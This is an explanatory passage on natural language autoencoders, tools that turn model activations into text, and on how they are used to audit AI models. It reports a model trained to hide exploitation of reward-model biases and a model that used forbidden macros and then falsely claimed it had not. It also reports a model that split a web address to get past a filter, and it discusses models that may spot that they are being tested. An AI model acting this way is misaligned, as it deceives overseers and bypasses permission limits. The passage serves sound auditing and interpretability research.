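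These percentages depend on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a conversation. If descriptions were independent, only about 0.6% would have to mention a test for 26% of conversations to be flagged. The rule can also miss suspicion of being tested. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own writing, probably because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only for comparisons.

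The researchers tested the measure by changing how much a situation should look like a test. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several differences were within the noise. Adding a "this is a test" direction to the model's activations raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. The second result is clearer but is weaker evidence, because the researchers added the direction to the same layer that the verbalizer reads.

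### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The most demanding test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had earlier trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

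An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To win, it had to find the common cause, which was that the model had learned about these biases and exploited them. Finding some odd recipes wasn't enough. Without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other tools for inspecting the model.

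In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it and read descriptions that identified this as a known bias of reward models. Neither the autoencoder's training text nor the recipe mentioned such a bias. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it had in effect been trained on the invented paper too. It may have detected the chocolate and supplied the explanation from that training, as Chalnev's second objection would predict. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it makes the descriptions ambiguous evidence that the activation contained the explanation.

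The result also depended on the choice of layer. When the autoencoder was for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, the usual choice, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The successful autoencoder was for a layer near the middle, where earlier work had located the concept. An auditor without that earlier work wouldn't know which layer to use. When agents could search the documents that had planted the objective, they found the invented paper almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help.

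### Paraphrases and garbled text

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. To look for private codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. These changes would have destroyed a code carried by word choice, punctuation or the order of points. Cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences, or removing their contradictions, lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information.

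The test is less able to detect codes that replace one idea with another. A translator that swaps "left" and "right" would pass it, because paraphrasing "turn right" or translating it into French keeps its meaning. The rabbit edit is better evidence about such codes, though it covers only a few words.

The descriptions seem to depend on the warm start and the penalty for drift to stay in readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, they degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up, which is the clearest sign that reconstruction alone doesn't favour readable text. Even with both safeguards, the quality of the writing declined steadily during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough optimisation would probably produce hidden codes eventually, although they haven't seen this in their main runs.

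### False claims

A more immediate problem is that some descriptions contain false statements. The description of the rabbit couplet quoted a line about "Wearing my white jacket" that was not in the prompt. To study such errors, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims about the text and check each claim against the text.

Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might correctly identify the subject as Joseon dynasty records but name a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were like this, wrong but related to the subject. False claims were frequent, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training while reconstruction improved. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), which repeated the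 training on three open models, found that false claims became more common.

The round trip helps somewhat in spotting false claims. When the researchers deleted one claim at a time, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim about the right subject worsened it more than removing an unrelated false claim. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle presumably still moves the reconstructor towards Korean history, so the reward can be higher for a plausible invention than for saying nothing, as it can when captions are scored by redrawing the image. The differences were also too noisy to show whether any individual claim was true.

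Claims repeated in the descriptions of nearby tokens were also more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and confirm what they find by other means. All of these measurements concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. There is no similar measurement for claims about what the model was planning or suspecting, which are the reason for building the tool.

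### Use in later audits

Anthropic has used the method in audits of new models since Opus 4.6. The reason for using it has become stronger because, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people to read.

During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used macros despite an instruction not to, then added a line to its program stating that it had used none. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which its visible text never mentioned. In June 2026, Anthropic automated this work for Claude Mythos 5. Simple probes flagged suspicious training conversations, and an agent based on Claude then read descriptions of the activations, looking for conflicts with the model's stated reasoning.

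Some descriptions added more than others to what the model's output already showed. In one case, a model without permission to use the internet split a web address into pieces to get past a filter, and described this as a connection check. The descriptions referred to a trick to bypass the filter, but that was already clear from the command. In another case, the model described an image that wasn't there, with no sign of doubt, while the descriptions repeatedly referred to the content as fabricated. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) built a test for cases like this, using tasks that lead a model to invent facts, but found the results too noisy for comparing versions of the method.

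The hardest case to interpret was a search that Mythos 5 abandoned after one step. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned running out of tokens, though a counter in the conversation showed 2.43 million left. Either the model stopped because it mistakenly worried about running out, or the verbalizer made the worry up, and the descriptions would look the same either way. Anthropic concludes only that the worry may have played a part, and warns that the descriptions are not reliable readings of a model's thoughts.

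The amount of computation required also limits the method. Anthropic's verbalizers write about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for a way to describe fewer tokens. They generated 4.7 million descriptions with the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for four open models. On three of their four datasets, describing 5% of the tokens was almost as likely to reveal the threat they were looking for as describing all of them. The best way to choose tokens was by their place in the conversation, such as the formatting between a message and its reply.

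Torrielli and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the ambiguity in Anthropic's audit. They used versions of the open models given extra training to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever using it. The verbalizers had been trained only with the original models, so they couldn't have learned which word was secret. The prompts didn't contain the word and were identical for all three versions of a model. Descriptions of the activations at the prompt tokens named the right word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time, so that information can only have come from the activations.

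In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from the retrained model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models they tried. The method worked less well on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. On those models, it did better than a method that used only the models' outputs but worse than the best existing techniques for comparing two models.

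## Whether a rebuilt activation shows that the description is true

A description can contain false claims and still let the reconstructor rebuild the activation well. Anthropic's researchers reported this themselves, and others have since tested how accurate a description must be to produce a good reconstruction.

### Starting from false summaries

The verbalizer first learns to describe activations from summaries that Claude writes. Two researchers changed those summaries to test how much the finished descriptions depend on them. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and their normal version of the system reached an FVE of 0.70.

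In one version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to all its descriptions, but the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. It never varied, so it gave the reconstructor no information, and it used up part of the 150-token limit. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, for example by comparing a list of retailers to Carthage's merchant networks. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of the descriptions still mentioned the city.

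Training on reconstruction can therefore remove material unrelated to the activation, but false statements that vary with the activation are harder to remove. In a third version, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false. When summarizing an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
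|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 graded the claims for 1,000 passages, marking a claim plausible if it judged the claim true of the text. After the false start, 99.3% of the system's claims were implausible, yet it rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal system. The normal system's claims also became less plausible as its reconstructions improved.

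The researchers suggest two explanations. A few true details may account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy, since Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even in the false summaries. A system trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which covers that word, reached an FVE of 0.67, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, the false statements may follow a pattern. If texts about dogs reliably produced false claims about cats, the reconstructor could learn to read "cats" as "dogs", which would be a private code. The 0.67 doesn't rule this out, because that system apparently learned from normal summaries. An independent reader could help decide between the two explanations, because it would understand the true details but not the code.

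### Reversing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. Take a description $z$ and change one claim $c$ to a false alternative, leaving everything else alone, to get $z_{\neg c}$. The claim's *grounding* is the resulting drop in the reconstruction score $\tilde r$, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one:

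$$\Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

If a description scores 0.84, and changing "Cornell" to "Yale" lowers the score to 0.83, the grounding of that claim is 0.01.

Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims from the autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions had a score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims had a grounding above 0.05, and 4.2% had one above 0.02. The result depends on careful editing. When a commercial model made the edits, about a third were faulty, mostly because they also changed other material, and these faults made grounding look about seven times as common.

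The 2% is a lower bound because reconstruction isn't very sensitive to single facts. In a related control, Dingeto checked for a topic the activation was known to contain, and the method recovered it only 28% of the time. If the claim test misses grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about $0.021 / 0.28 = 7.5\%$, which is still small.

Most of the specific facts also seem to be missing from the activation. Linear probes recovered about 6% of them after correction for chance, compared with about 18% for the general topic. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of its score, while masking its content words left 4%. The score on this system therefore comes mainly from the general meaning, and the verbalizer adds details that the activation may not have contained.

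### A story about Mia

With real text, it is hard to know exactly what an activation contains. Dingeto therefore trained small language models on stories made from a template. In each story, a name, a place and an object appear before the point where the verbalizer reads the activation, and an activity and an ending come after it.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she later juggles and finds a bead. The verbalizer's description scored 0.94, although it put her at a market with a mirror and then had her painting and finding a shell.

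| Claim | True? | Drop in score when reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The name is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 |
| She has a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the true one. Its dependence on the claim about painting is especially odd, because the story hadn't reached the activity yet, so the activation couldn't contain it. The word "paint" must have given the reconstructor some other information.

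Such codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. Dingeto exposed them by giving the descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. In the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor. The result was nearly the same with an independent reconstructor trained on differently worded descriptions.

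This test can find codes that paraphrasing would miss, such as "market" standing for "forest". This is the same kind of code as the earlier swap of "left" and "right", and the networks developed it on their own.

### Training the model to stay readable

Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer in the Qwen system for making grounded claims. The reward rose because the verbalizer rearranged its sentences, but a separate check of individual claims found no improvement.

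Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, trains the model under study instead. It adds simple linear readers to the model during training and rewards the model for keeping chosen facts readable in its activations:

$$\text{training loss} = E_{\text{text}} + w\, E_{\text{facts}}$$

Here $E_{\text{text}}$ is the model's ordinary error in predicting text, $E_{\text{facts}}$ is the linear readers' error in recovering the chosen facts from the activation, and $w$ is the weight on the second error. Training adjusts the model and the linear readers together to minimize the total. The readers work directly on the activation, so there is no text that could hide a code.

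In the template stories, this worked almost perfectly. New verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly, the reconstruction depended on those facts, and no codes appeared. Results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. There, the chosen facts were whether each of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. About 44% of the words the verbalizer stated were correct, up from 6%, but it still often stated false words that the reconstruction depended on.

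Probes did much better than the verbalizer. Dingeto replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, choosing those that kept the reconstruction score highest. This removed about 87% of the score penalty for false words, so the score barely distinguished them from true ones. A probe reading the activation still ranked a true word above a false one 95% of the time, compared with 51% for a model trained without RECAP.

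The protection covers only the chosen content. For other words, the probe did no better than on the ordinary model. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the linear readers, so developers would have to keep using them. A fact can also be readable without affecting what the model does. An overseer would need to choose the content in advance and label examples of it, which is easy for words in a text but hard for a hidden plan.

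### Reasoning or a good guess

Math problems can be used to test descriptions of something that isn't in the text. If a model has to answer a problem immediately, it has to do any working in its activations. Two other researchers gave about 900 competition problems to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and described each model's activation just before it answered.

Some descriptions looked impressive. When Gemma correctly answered that the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5) is 2, the description included the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the result. But such cases were rare. On the 123 easiest problems, 76% of the descriptions before Gemma's correct answers contained at least a hint of relevant working, but only 16% resembled a line of reasoning. Before its wrong answers, the figures were 14% and about 1%.

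A verbalizer could produce the same pattern by guessing. Chalnev objected that a verbalizer can reason for itself, so it might work out the problem and the likely answer, then invent steps to connect them. Correct answers are easier to explain this way than wrong ones. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake descriptions from the problem alone, without access to the activation. A single fake usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real description, but the best of ten was about as good. A good reconstruction therefore can't show that the verbalizer read the steps from the activation.

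The reconstructions were also too coarse to confirm details. The researchers varied the price in a problem about buying soup with a dollar. For all three models, the average activation across these versions was closer to the true activation than the rebuilt one was. FVE can still be high on ordinary text, because it depends on how much the test activations differ from one another. Suppose the reconstruction error is 0.3. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 on varied text, the FVE is $1 - 0.3/1 = 0.7$. If the activations are so alike that guessing the average gives an error of only 0.1, the FVE is $1 - 0.3/0.1 = -2$.

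Activation oracles are a related kind of tool. They answer questions about activations and are trained on examples with known answers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles for Qwen3 gave the same few numbers regardless of the arithmetic problem. Many of their apparent successes came from recovering nearby text or from the oracle's own knowledge. The paper recommends also testing every such tool without the activation, which is the same control as asking a reader to rebuild code without a description.

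### When more training makes descriptions worse

Training longer on the round trip doesn't reliably make descriptions more truthful. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues compared the fraction of variance explained (FVE) during training with an index of unsupported claims and bad writing. The two had correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96 on the three models, so the descriptions got worse as the reconstructions got better.

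Over the same period, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the text. For example, a judge could tell more often whether Alice had lent Bob a book or Bob had lent it to Alice. Descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released were also informative despite many unsupported claims. Between 76% and 93% of their claims had no support in the text or contradicted it, yet a judge who read only the description could pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Some of the unsupported claims may be true statements about what the model expected next, so the 76% to 93% range probably overstates how many claims were false.

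Lek and colleagues also found that the usual score ignores some true information. It rewards only the best single guess at the activation. For activations and guesses of length 1, the lowest possible average error is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average is zero, so the error is 2. A description that correctly rules out north and south leaves east and west, whose average is also zero, and so it earns nothing.

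Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, a description that rules out north now helps. Descriptions trained this way were about as useful, and the share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B. Most claims were still unsupported because the new reward also doesn't depend on whether the text supports them.

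In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing tracked several auditing skills during training, using Qwen3-8B and averaging the results over 12 runs. For one skill, they tested whether descriptions revealed when a book was written, which the model itself could identify better from the descriptions than from the book's text. For another, they tested whether a description of the model's state before a mathematical answer named a plausible technique for solving the problem.

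Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. The scores for the book's date and the mathematical technique then declined, while reconstruction continued to improve until training ended at step 500. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer drops information that matters little to reconstruction and uses the space for information that matters more. Copying the text is one way to include more useful information. When they gave the verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its descriptions contained runs of 11.2 copied tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, so copying could account for most of this system's score of about 0.8.

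Bazzani and Mossing trained their systems for 50 more steps with an added reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which checked the descriptions' claims against the text and several possible continuations. The claims became substantially more accurate and the other scores mostly held up, but the descriptions became less sensitive to ideas that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

Applying this supervision throughout training made the descriptions vague. For an announcement about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary system wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The supervised system described an academic event, probably at a university, which is correct but less informative. The judge also ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them. Such supervision could make a description's checkable claims more accurate, and so more convincing, without improving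 the claims an auditor cares about most.

### Choosing between similar accounts

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) applies the relabelling proof to these systems and concludes that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from a description. The proof does not show how much a reader learns in practice, so Denamganaï tested that with line-ups of short accounts.

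For each of about 90 conversations, a model wrote one true account and eight false ones that changed one or two details. A judge model then read the description of an activation and tried to choose the true account. Denamganaï measured how far the description moved the judge from the score it got with mismatched evidence towards a perfect score:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score with mismatched evidence}}{1 - \text{score with mismatched evidence}}$$

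The gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% when the judge read the conversation itself. Descriptions were much better for identifying the conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. This resembles Chalnev's result, in which a description of Sarah's marbles could single out the activation for a text about Alice's apples.

A private code doesn't explain the poor results for Qwen, because a reconstructor built for Gemma could use Qwen's descriptions as well as Qwen's own reconstructor could. With Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's on some line-ups, which suggests that it shared a convention with its verbalizer.

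An auditor could answer all of these questions by reading the conversation. Denamganaï therefore added one that the conversation doesn't answer, which was whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. To find out, Denamganaï ran the model again without the hint. A linear probe found this information in the activations of both models, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing had seen little progress on a similar test after the first 100 steps, and suggested that the activations might contain little information of that kind. In Denamganaï's experiment, at least, the activations did contain it, and the verbalizer left it out.

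### Small models and larger ones

Most of these critical tests used small models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the private codes came from far smaller networks. Larger models may give better descriptions. Among Anthropic's released systems, 93% of claims were unsupported for the 7-billion-parameter model, and still 76% for the 27- and 70-billion-parameter models.

Claude Opus 4.6, which is much more capable than any of these models, did better in Anthropic's own check. About 64% of its descriptions' claims about themes were true, as were 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. The comparison with Qwen's 7.6% is inexact because the graders and texts were different. But Opus's system had a lower FVE than Qwen's, 0.61 compared with 0.70, so the system with the better reconstruction score had a smaller share of true claims.

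### Identifying a state and explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a general account of what reconstruction misses. Its example is a description with two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state, so the reconstructor may not need the second, which explains the state's role. Replacing the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only if the new wording moved the rebuilt activation further from the original.

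They contrast this with changing the model's internal activity and observing the effect. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced internal activity that seemed to represent Texas with activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the original activity had meant something else, the replacement would probably not have had that effect.

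In the rabbit couplet example from Anthropic's study, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description changed both the rebuilt activation and the model's rhyme. This seems to count against Šekrst and Geld, but they reply that the new word merely points to a different state, and that the model's behaviour then shows what that state does. Their reply seems right. The example also shows how useful the descriptions can be, since the reconstructor lets researchers test a claim about the model with an experiment that could prove it wrong.

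Such an experiment needs a comparison with unrelated edits. In the mathematics test, Gemma had to find the smallest $n$ for which $2^n - 1$ and $2^n + 1$ are both composite. It answered 561 instead of 6, and the description mentioned Carmichael numbers, of which 561 is the smallest. Replacing that idea with powers of two led Gemma to the right answer. But across 65 such problems, edits of this kind corrected 11 answers and edits taken from a different problem corrected 10, so almost any disturbance may have been enough to change a wrong answer.

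Anthropic's experiment with rewards for even numbers included a comparison with random changes, so the edited description had some specific effect. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the model's choice, but doubt that this shows a belief about rewards. Telling a model that even numbers carry a penalty could also change its answers, whatever it believed before. The edit shows how the model uses new information, but is weaker evidence of what the original state contained.

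Anthropic's audit of the model with a hidden objective and its study of the replies in Russian suggest that the explanations are sometimes right. In both cases, somebody could check the explanation against the training data. Šekrst and Geld argue that this kind of check is missing for the concerns that matter most, such as deception by a model whose developers planted nothing and don't know what to look for. That seems too strong, since developers can still edit descriptions of any model they can run. However, they may not know what change in behaviour to expect.

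Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the parts of a description that identify a state separately from those that explain it, and marking untested explanations as hypotheses. If reversing an explanation doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the reconstruction score gives the explanation no support. If the activation does change, researchers can put the difference into the model and compare its behaviour with what the explanation predicts. Šekrst and Geld also propose reporting how often the checkable claims are false, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the claims that can't be checked. This estimate is rough because nobody knows whether errors about the text and errors about the model's thinking are about equally common.

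Suspicion of being tested is one explanation that still needs this work. Anthropic's measure of it mostly fell when prompts became more realistic, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a measure of artificial-looking text would fall too. To separate the two, a researcher could keep the artificial formatting and add convincing evidence that the user is real. The measure should then fall if it tracks suspicion of a test, and stay about the same if it tracks the formatting.
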